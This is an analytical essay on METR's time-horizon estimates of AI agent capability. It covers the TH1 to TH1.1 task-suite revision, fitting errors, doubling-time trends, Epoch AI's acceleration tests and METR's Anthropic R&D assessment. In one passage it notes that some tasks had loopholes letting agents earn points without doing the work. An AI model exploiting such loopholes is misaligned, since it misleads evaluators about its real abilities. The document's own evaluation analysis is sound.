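Thomas Kwa, the first author of the March 2025 paper, disagreed with some claims in *How to game the METR plot*. But in METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, he put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of concerns. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He added that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

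Kwa explained that the team had done the minimum work needed to establish a robust result, because writing tasks and timing people were so expensive. The team wanted to measure the long-run slope, and he still stood by one doubling every six to seven months. The 170 tasks had been enough for this, but they were becoming too few for testing future models because the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours.

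This is a good defence of the six-year trend, which covers a huge range of horizons, but a much weaker defence of any estimate of the pace within 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and their estimated horizons of 56 and 289 minutes imply a doubling time of 3.8 months. Keeping the first estimate fixed and moving the second to either end of its interval gives doubling times of two to nine months. The two models share some of that error, so this range is too wide, but TH1 still could not show whether progress that year was faster than before.

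The 80% horizon is even less certain, because it also depends on how steep the curve is. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes versus 32). Claude Opus 4.5 had done unusually well on long tasks, which flattened its curve.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of passing a task, one failure reduces the log-likelihood by as much as ten failures on tasks with a 50% chance. Fitting a shallower curve avoids this penalty. METR demonstrated the effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

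Kwa would prefer a flexible curve that can bend separately at the top and bottom, constrained so that success never rises with task length. He said METR had not used one because there were too few tasks, the 80% horizon had been "kind of an afterthought", METR wanted a method that was easy to understand, and a flexible curve would take more computing time. Reproducing the full analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

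A 99% horizon would be more useful for work that is worth automating only if the AI almost never fails. Kwa estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, far more than TH1 had in total. A simple calculation supports a number of that size. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 unrelated tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on that many would be reasonable evidence of a rate above 99%. With 14 tasks, the same agent would get a perfect score 87% of the time, and many less reliable agents would often get one too.

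The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR says on its estimates page that such tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It still expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

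## January 2026: the estimates change when the tasks change

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 and used it to re-measure 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. The models were the same, so any difference in their horizons had to come from the tasks, the software that runs the agents, or chance. The oldest of the 14 models had shorter horizons than before and the newest had longer ones, so the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

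### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, for a total of 228. All the added tasks are HCAST tasks that METR had left out of TH1 and that later passed its quality checks. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 have a new definition, 13 have a new human time, and 13 have both. Most of the revised or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent earn points without doing the work.

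The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its agents from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

About two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 (155 of 228) come from TH1. But these include the 66 very short SWAA tasks, which have little effect on the horizons of recent models. Of the 162 longer tasks, 73 are new and, if all of METR's revisions were to longer tasks, only 36 are unchanged from TH1.

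| | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time, 2019 to 2025 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days, using TH1 horizons for the three oldest models |

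METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on TH1.1. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher.

The additional long tasks narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's interval considerably. But GPT-5's interval did not narrow in relative terms (the upper end is 4.1 times the lower end on both suites), and the GPT-4 model's interval became slightly wider.

### Where the steeper slope comes from

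OpenAI released this version of GPT-4 in November 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 640 days later. On TH1, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 138 minutes, which is log₂(138/8.5) = 4.0 doublings, or one every 159 days. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.6 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 109 days.

The new suite therefore added 1.9 doublings to the gap between the same two models. About 1.2 of these, or two thirds of the apparent extra progress, come from a lower horizon for GPT-4, which was more than two years old. About 0.6 come from a higher horizon for GPT-5.

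Other pairs of models changed in quite different ways.

| Pair of models | Days between releases | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 476 | 175 days | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 115 days | 113 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |

The two suites give almost the same growth rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, a period that covers most of 2025. TH1.1 mainly makes growth before February 2025 look faster, which affects estimates of when any acceleration began. The doubling time in the last row is longer under TH1.1 because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%. The ratio between their horizons fell from 2.1 to 1.5, even though the two models were released less than four months apart and attempted the same tasks.

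GPT-4's horizon may have moved so far because it lies among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each TH1.1 task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises over that range. A small change in a model's success rate there can therefore move its horizon a long way. If the odds of success are (h/t)^β, changing the odds by a factor of 1.3 moves the horizon by a factor of 1.3^(1/β), which is 1.3 when β = 1 but 2.4 when β = 0.3. GPT-4's horizon fell by a factor of 2.4, so a modest drop in its success rate on minutes-long tasks could explain it.

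The January figures also include the regularisation penalty that METR removed in March. According to METR's modelling note, the penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which makes the trend look steeper. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon were 20% lower and GPT-4's were unchanged, the doubling time between them would be 115 days instead of 109. The penalty applied to both suites, so it cannot account for much of the difference between their results.

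### Why the six-year trend did not move

METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the agent software, so METR kept their TH1 horizons and joined them to the TH1.1 horizons of the later models. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 came out within a day of the old one. (Both figures are shorter than the 207 days in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, whose data ended with o3.)

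This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three points that did not change are the most influential ones in the fit. When some horizons change, the slope of a regression line changes by

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)Δyᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where xᵢ is a model's release date, x̄ is the average date and Δyᵢ is the change in the logarithm of its horizon. For the three oldest models, Δyᵢ is zero.

Six of the models in METR's comparison set a new record when they came out: the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line through these six alone gives a doubling time of 172 days on TH1 and 137 on TH1.1, close to METR's 165 and 131. METR's two fits use slightly different sets of models, but these use the same six for both suites, so the faster trend on TH1.1 does not depend on which models METR chose to re-measure.

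Adding the three oldest models almost cancels the effect. The same six changes would then shorten the doubling time only from 196 days to 191. The effect shrinks because the oldest models make the sum in the denominator about eight times as large and pull the average date back to mid-2023, between the two GPT-4 releases. Lowering a point near the average date moves the line down but hardly tilts it. The lower GPT-4 horizons instead worsen the fit, and METR found the combined trend slightly less straight, with a slightly lower R².

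Re-measuring the oldest models would probably not have changed much either. Their horizons are mostly well under a minute, so the estimates depend on the SWAA tasks, and METR added none of those. METR already counted GPT-2 as failing every longer task, and 73 more failures on HCAST tasks would barely change its curve. The doubling time fitted over six years is therefore robust to changes in the longer tasks, but METR did not test in TH1.1 how it depends on the short ones.

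### How much the new software contributed

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, which helps separate the effect of changing the tasks from the effect of changing the software. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
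| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software raised o3's horizon by only 3% on the TH1.1 tasks, whereas changing the tasks raised it by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. METR concluded that most of the changes in the estimates come from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and that relatively little comes from the software.

The results on the TH1 tasks are less consistent. Moving to Inspect raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. Only three individual tasks had significantly different scores, and METR found no pattern in the outliers.

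GPT-4o's horizon fell by about 35% when METR changed only the software, and by as much when it changed only the tasks. METR did not run this comparison for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the model whose horizon fell most, so the software could have contributed more to that fall than to other models' falls.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 provides a cleaner test because METR ran it on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its horizon still fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The doubling time between this model and GPT-5 is 188 days under the old estimates and 148 under the new ones. This drop of about a fifth matches the one in METR's trend since 2023, so the steeper slope can be explained without the change in software.

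### A different mix of difficulty

METR says the estimates changed because the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty". If the changes to the suite made short tasks harder for AI on average, and long tasks easier for their stated length, the estimated time horizons of older models would fall and those of newer models would rise. METR also changed the human times of 26 tasks, which could have the same effect without altering any agent's success rate.

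Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope because they expected the choice of tasks to shift every model's estimate in the same direction. TH1.1 instead lowered the estimates for the GPT-4 models and raised those for the 2025 models, the kind of error that changes the slope.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within TH1's confidence interval, but adds that this comparison is too lenient. The interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely.

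The TH1 and TH1.1 estimates do not agree especially closely, even by the lenient standard. TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days is just above the lower end of TH1's interval, at 129, and TH1's doubling time of 165 days is outside TH1.1's interval, which ends at 161. TH1.1's horizon for GPT-4, 3.6 minutes, is also below the bottom of TH1's interval for that model.

A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose two suites with n₁ and n₂ tasks share m of them, and all the tasks come from the same population. For a simple average over tasks, the typical change from the old suite to the new one is

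√(1 + n₁/n₂ − 2m/n₂)

times the standard error of the old average. Leaving out SWAA, n₁ is 104 and n₂ is 162. In growth rates, the trend since 2023 went from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year, which is about two of TH1's standard errors.

| Tasks in common | Typical change, in TH1 standard errors | Chance of a change of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 12% |
| 36, counting revised tasks as new | 1.09 | 7% |
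| 89, counting revised tasks as unchanged | 0.74 | 0.7% |

These percentages are only a guide, because the formula ignores task families and the change of software, and a regression slope is not a simple average. Revised tasks are only partly new, so the answer lies somewhere between the last two rows. A change this large would be fairly surprising if METR had only drawn more tasks of the same kind, so METR's explanation is more plausible than luck alone.

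If METR is right, the 131-day and 165-day figures are growth rates for two different mixes of tasks, and the first does not correct an error in the second. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts the slight change in what it measures. But neither confidence interval accounts for the other mixes METR could reasonably have chosen, so the real uncertainty about the recent doubling time is wider than either interval.

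METR attributes the shift to having updated its tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". It had published principles for choosing tasks, but they were broad. The March 2025 paper describes the suite as designed to capture skills for research or software engineering, which many different mixes of tasks could do. A week before the release of TH1.1, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's limitations note that the distribution was "not super well-defined". He added that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. The choice of tasks therefore depends partly on what models can't yet do when METR writes them, and not only on what software engineers do.

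### Long tasks with estimated times

TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human baselines for only five of them, compared with six in TH1. The share with baselines fell from 43% to 16%. Reliance on estimated times also grew across the whole suite, from 12% of tasks (21 of 169) in the March 2025 paper to the 29% that Nguyen and Fithian counted in TH1.1.

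For tasks without reliable baselines, METR uses expert estimates or the time someone took while testing the task. METR later compared its estimates with successful baselines on tasks that had both. According to METR's modelling note, 80% of estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single baseline. If baseline errors are independent, the average of four baselines would be within a factor of about 1.6 80% of the time. The estimates may be worse for the long tasks, because METR could only check tasks that at least one person had finished.

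So the narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5 overstates the gain in precision. With more tasks, the estimate depends less on which long tasks happen to be in the suite, but the bootstrap treats a guess that a task takes 16 hours as if METR had timed it. The concern that misjudged long tasks could distort the 2025 speed-up applies more strongly to TH1.1 than to the suite it replaced.

METR tested part of this problem by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, while those of older models changed less. Reducing GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon by 15% would lengthen the doubling time since the November 2023 GPT-4 from 109 days to 113, a small change compared with the 50-day difference between the two suites' estimates. However, the cap cannot correct errors in tasks listed at under eight hours, such as a two-hour task that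 METR listed as six hours, and these errors affect the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons.

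## 2024 to 2026: did the doubling time fall from seven months to four?

The idea that progress had sped up began in METR's original paper, where Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". A line fitted to the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period. They put little confidence in the recent trend because it depended on only seven frontier models (six in the first version of the paper).

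They also found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, with p = 0.006. If the old trend had continued, a model would land that far from it about once in 170 tries. But the chart had 12 frontier models, and the chance that at least one of them would land that far from the trend is about 7%. The result is strong evidence only if o3 was the one model to check.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He added that the data would also fit a one-time jump at o3 followed by growth at the old rate, and he expected a doubling about every 170 days over the next two years.

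The TH1 horizons available at the time support his caveat. From o1 to o3, the horizon rose from 39 to 94 minutes in 132 days, a doubling time of 104 days. From o3 to GPT-5, it rose from 94 to 138 minutes in 113 days, a doubling time of 204 days, which is close to the historical rate.

By early 2026, some commentators read METR's new TH1.1 estimates as tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The original seven-month doubling time corresponds to growth of about 3.4 times a year.

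### The answer depends on the start date

METR itself published doubling times for three different starting points when it released TH1.1.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) | Yearly growth on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 horizons for the oldest models | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
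| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date because horizons hardly grew between March 2023 and May 2024. On TH1.1, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, has one of about 5 minutes, which is half a doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 18 months after GPT-4o with a horizon of 320 minutes, a further six doublings. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes the flat period, so it gives a longer doubling time than one that starts in 2024.

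The seven-month and four-month figures also cover overlapping periods. The seven-month average since 2019 already includes the recent models, so if those models improved faster, the earlier ones must have improved more slowly than the average. Splitting the period at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 avoids the overlap. Both rows of the table use the two-second horizon that Kwa and colleagues give GPT-2.

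| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 216 days per doubling | 147 days per doubling | 1.5 times |
| TH1.1 | 256 days per doubling | 116 days per doubling | 2.2 times |

The rows differ almost entirely because the measured horizon of this version of GPT-4 fell when METR changed the tasks. The lower value makes growth before GPT-4 look slower and growth after it look faster, and both effects increase the apparent speed-up.

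### Why short windows give noisy slopes

The standard error of a slope is s/√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². If n models are spread evenly over a window of T years, the sum is about nT²/12, so the standard error is about s√12/(T√n). Halving T doubles the error. If the density of models stays the same, halving the window also halves n, which multiplies the error by another √2, for a total increase of 2√2, or about 2.8 times.

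Suppose a new frontier model comes out every three months, the true doubling time is six months, and each model's time horizon is typically above or below the trend by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4).

| Window | Models | Standard error, in doublings a year | Range containing 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16 | 0.11 | 5.4 to 6.7 months |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.31 | 4.6 to 8.6 months |
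| 1 year | 4 | 0.89 | 3.2 to 49 months |

An estimate of four months from one year of data would not be surprising even if the true doubling time were still seven months, though the same estimate from four years of data would be good evidence of a speed-up. Greenblatt's 135-day figure for 2025 covered less than eight months.

METR gave no interval for its 89-day estimate. Seven models spread over the 18 months after GPT-4o, with the same scatter as in the example, would give a rough range of 75 to 108 days. This range leaves out error from the choice of tasks, which also matters more in a short window. Allowing for that error by scaling up METR's interval for the trend since 2023 widens the range to roughly 70 to 130 days.

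Noise of this size could not make a steady 196-day doubling time look like 89 days. But the calculation assumes that the start date was chosen without looking at the data.

### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Random scatter always produces some stretches that look steeper than the rest. Someone who tests one date fixed in advance, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 5% chance of finding a break that isn't there. If they instead try ten dates and report the most striking one, that chance would be 40% if the tests were independent. It is lower because the tests share data, but still well above 5%. Choosing the most striking date also tends to exaggerate the size of any real change.

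In 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That is a reason, independent of the trend data, to expect a break that year. But people still chose "since 2024" after seeing a flat stretch end at about that time.

Models that came out after the claim provide a fairer test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the March 2025 paper, has a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after it. The old doubling time of 207 days would have led to a horizon of 150 minutes by then, and a doubling time of 143 days to 225 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so the old trend's projection is just below the interval. On TH1, that projection is 140 minutes, which is inside the interval because the lower bound is 110. This test favours the faster trend only moderately.

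Plotting only record-setting models can also add bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured horizon is too high by luck. If that luck is equally large every year, it raises the whole line without changing its slope. But more developers now release strong models, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a larger overestimate than the highest of a few. If every measurement has an independent error of half a doubling, the best of eight equally capable models will on average appear 0.43 doublings ahead of the best of two. If the number of competitors grew from two to eight over two years, this would add about 0.2 doublings a year to the trend with no real progress.

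That bias is too small to explain the speed-up. On TH1.1, time horizons have grown by 1.9 doublings a year since 2019 and by 4.1 a year since 2024. The bias is probably even smaller, because models share much of their measurement error.

A fit that counts each record equally also gives more weight to periods when records are frequent. When progress stalls, no model sets a record, so the chart has a gap there instead of a row of flat points.

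### Epoch AI's test on four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, addressed several of these problems by testing for acceleration on four measures. Two were METR's TH1.1 horizons, on a logarithmic scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The other two were an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

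Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which for METR's data means a constant doubling time. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, so both the level and the slope could differ. For a third, Epoch used a statistical criterion to choose whether the line should bend and on what date. The remaining five allowed growth to speed up gradually, and the fastest of them reaches infinity at a finite date.

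A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, starting with January 2024 for METR's horizons, and measured how well the curve predicted the results of models released in the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. Finally, it checked whether leaving out any one observation would change which curve ranked first.

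Epoch also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same main conclusions each time. One version contained only record-setting models, and another contained all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values of the best score so far. In one of these, Epoch drew a straight line between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

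METR's horizons, ECI and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models performed best on all three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves with gradual acceleration also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

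The ECI result matters most for METR's trend because ECI does not depend on METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. Errors in those figures could make time horizons appear to accelerate without causing a break in ECI.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

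The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. The measures also aren't independent evidence, since they largely track the same companies' models. Epoch sorted models by type, which avoids searching for the best break date, but it chose this division in 2026, when people already suspected reasoning models had changed the trend.

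### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

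The published evidence for this estimate mainly concerns AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, rather than time horizons. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Doubling the slope of AECI would halve the doubling time of the horizon if AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, but that relationship is not guaranteed.

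The comparison also starts too late to test for a break in 2024. METR's baseline period already includes most of the months of faster horizon growth, so the assessment is about a possible second speed-up.

The size of the change depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a change of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis choices, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

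According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Recent internal models make that reading harder to defend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

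METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, accepts this explanation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, suggests a different cause. In ordinary ECI data, the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had their own roughly twofold speed-up in late 2025. Both could come from training reasoning models on a large scale, which Anthropic did later. On this account, Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI after a speed-up that OpenAI had already had, so the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice.

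### Noise, a break or gradual acceleration

TH1 provides the strongest case for steady growth. Its intervals for the trends since 2019 and since 2023 overlap heavily, and the gap between the two trends grew only when METR changed the tasks. The tasks may also explain part of the apparent burst in 2024. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a modest gain in ability could quickly move a model's time horizon through that range.

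That cannot explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already above the range at 60 minutes. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon still doubled about every 113 days, and TH1 gives almost the same figure. With the Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate held fixed, the TH1.1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to doubling times of 76 to 182 days, all shorter than the long-run 196 days. The main weakness of this evidence is that METR had estimated, rather than measured, how long most of the longest tasks take humans. But ECI doesn't have that weakness, and it accelerated too. Steady growth is therefore the least likely of the three explanations, although noise and changes in the tasks may have made the speed-up look larger than it was.

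A break and gradual acceleration are harder to tell apart. Both make the doubling time shorter as the start date moves later, and Epoch found that curves of both kinds predicted well. After 2024, the doubling time should have settled at a new, shorter value if there was one break, but kept falling if growth was speeding up gradually.

| Period | Horizon on TH1.1 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2024 to February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 days |
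| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |

The doubling time did not fall during this period. It may not have risen either, because GPT-4o's interval extends to 10 minutes, and starting from that value would give a doubling time of 111 days for the earlier period. This pattern fits a break in 2024 better than gradual acceleration, though a jump followed by a moderately faster trend would also fit. After o3, horizons doubled every 137 days on TH1 and every 158 days on TH1.1, which is faster than the long-run rate but slower than every four months.

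The Anthropic assessment is the best evidence that growth has sped up again since then. If its twofold figure applied to horizons, a doubling time of 113 days would have fallen to about 57 days. The 1.4-fold figure that includes other companies' models would imply a fall to about 81 days.

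## February to May 2026: the best models outgrow the task suite

Three weeks after METR began using TH1.1, a model neared the limit of what the suite's tasks could measure. On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its fitting code, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the suite's longest task, which takes just under 30 hours.

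METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares the suite with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Since 2024 the best models' MMLU scores have all bunched between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, and differences that small could be noise. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation instead stretches its confidence interval upwards, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5.

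TH1.1 has 19 tasks that METR estimates take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of them reliably, ten at least once but not reliably, and five never.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the 14.5-hour estimate to eight hours or to 20. This is plausible because the model's curve is flat. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that gives a steepness β of about 0.6, compared with 0.8 to 1 in the March 2025 data. At β = 0.6, predicted success falls only from 56% on eight-hour tasks to 37% on 30-hour tasks. One task in 19 changes the success rate by about five percentage points. The estimate would move from 14.5 hours to eight if the success rate around that length fell from 50% to 41%, and to 20 hours if it rose to 55%.

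### The regularisation mistake

The mistake that METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep curves. Its code did not simply look for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It looked for the values that maximise

C · Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²,

with C = 10. The sum is the one that METR's method normally maximises, with w as the weight for the task's family. The last term subtracts more the steeper the curve is, so the code always settled on a curve slightly flatter than the one that fits best.

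In practice, a flatter curve usually crosses 50% at a different task length, though it doesn't have to. The penalty applies only to β, so h is fitted without one, and the best h always makes the agent's average predicted success rate equal its average observed rate. To keep the same average, a flatter curve must predict less success on short tasks and more on long ones, so it crosses the steeper curve at some task length in between.

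Flattening the curve moves the 50% point further from the pivot. A strong model, which passes most of its attempts, usually passes tasks at the pivot, so its 50% point lies at longer tasks and flattening lengthens its horizon. Flattening shortens the horizon of a weak model, which usually fails tasks at the pivot. The following invented agents both have their pivot at three hours.

| Agent | β | Success on three-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
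|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, no penalty | 0.60 | 70% | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| Strong, with penalty | 0.53 | 70% | 14.4 hours | 63 minutes |
| Weak, no penalty | 0.60 | 30% | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Weak, with penalty | 0.53 | 30% | 37 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

A 12% change in steepness is enough to produce the whole gap between METR's two estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. That model's horizon fell by about 17% when METR fixed the code, close to the 20% maximum for recent models. METR says earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, though some of their 80% horizons changed more. METR kept the penalty in the code but made it too weak to matter by raising C to 100,000.

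### Easy failures and other curves

Finding one mistake led METR to look for others. On 20 March it published its modelling note, which tests other reasonable modelling choices. The note concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon, because it has the fewest hard tasks to constrain its curve, so its estimate depends most on assumptions.

One weakness of the logistic curve is its sensitivity to failures on very easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to nine if all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as passes. METR's figures imply that the curve's slope, β, then rises from about 0.6 to about 0.95, so the curve predicts 24% success on 30-hour tasks instead of 37%. The same change did not substantially shorten any other model's 50% horizon.

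METR tried several curves that are less sensitive to such failures:

- One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a failure rate of at least one in 200.
- Others replace the logistic function with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or minimise squared errors, which makes a surprising failure less costly.
- Some assume no formula at all. The simplest just averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.
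- Another keeps the logistic curve but gives every model the same steepness.

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. The alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% compared with the standard fit and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Estimates for most other models changed less than those for Claude Opus 4.6.

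METR tested which curves predict best by holding back one task family at a time, refitting a model's curve without it, and predicting the model's results on that family. The version with a shared steepness did best on both of METR's measures of error, and Nguyen and Fithian later replicated this result. METR's figures imply that this version gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours, 30% below the standard estimate.

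That is a better reason to doubt the 12-hour estimate than the existence of other curves. Each model's results give little evidence of how steep its curve should be, and a few odd failures can make the curve unusually flat. A shared steepness uses the results from all the models. It could still be wrong for Claude Opus 4.6 if that model is less consistent on easy tasks than its predecessors, but the cross-validation suggests that fitting a separate steepness for every model adds more noise than information.

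### Leaving out the public tasks

The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR asks developers not to train on them, but a model could still have seen them. Excluding these tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR compared the model with Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not always pass.

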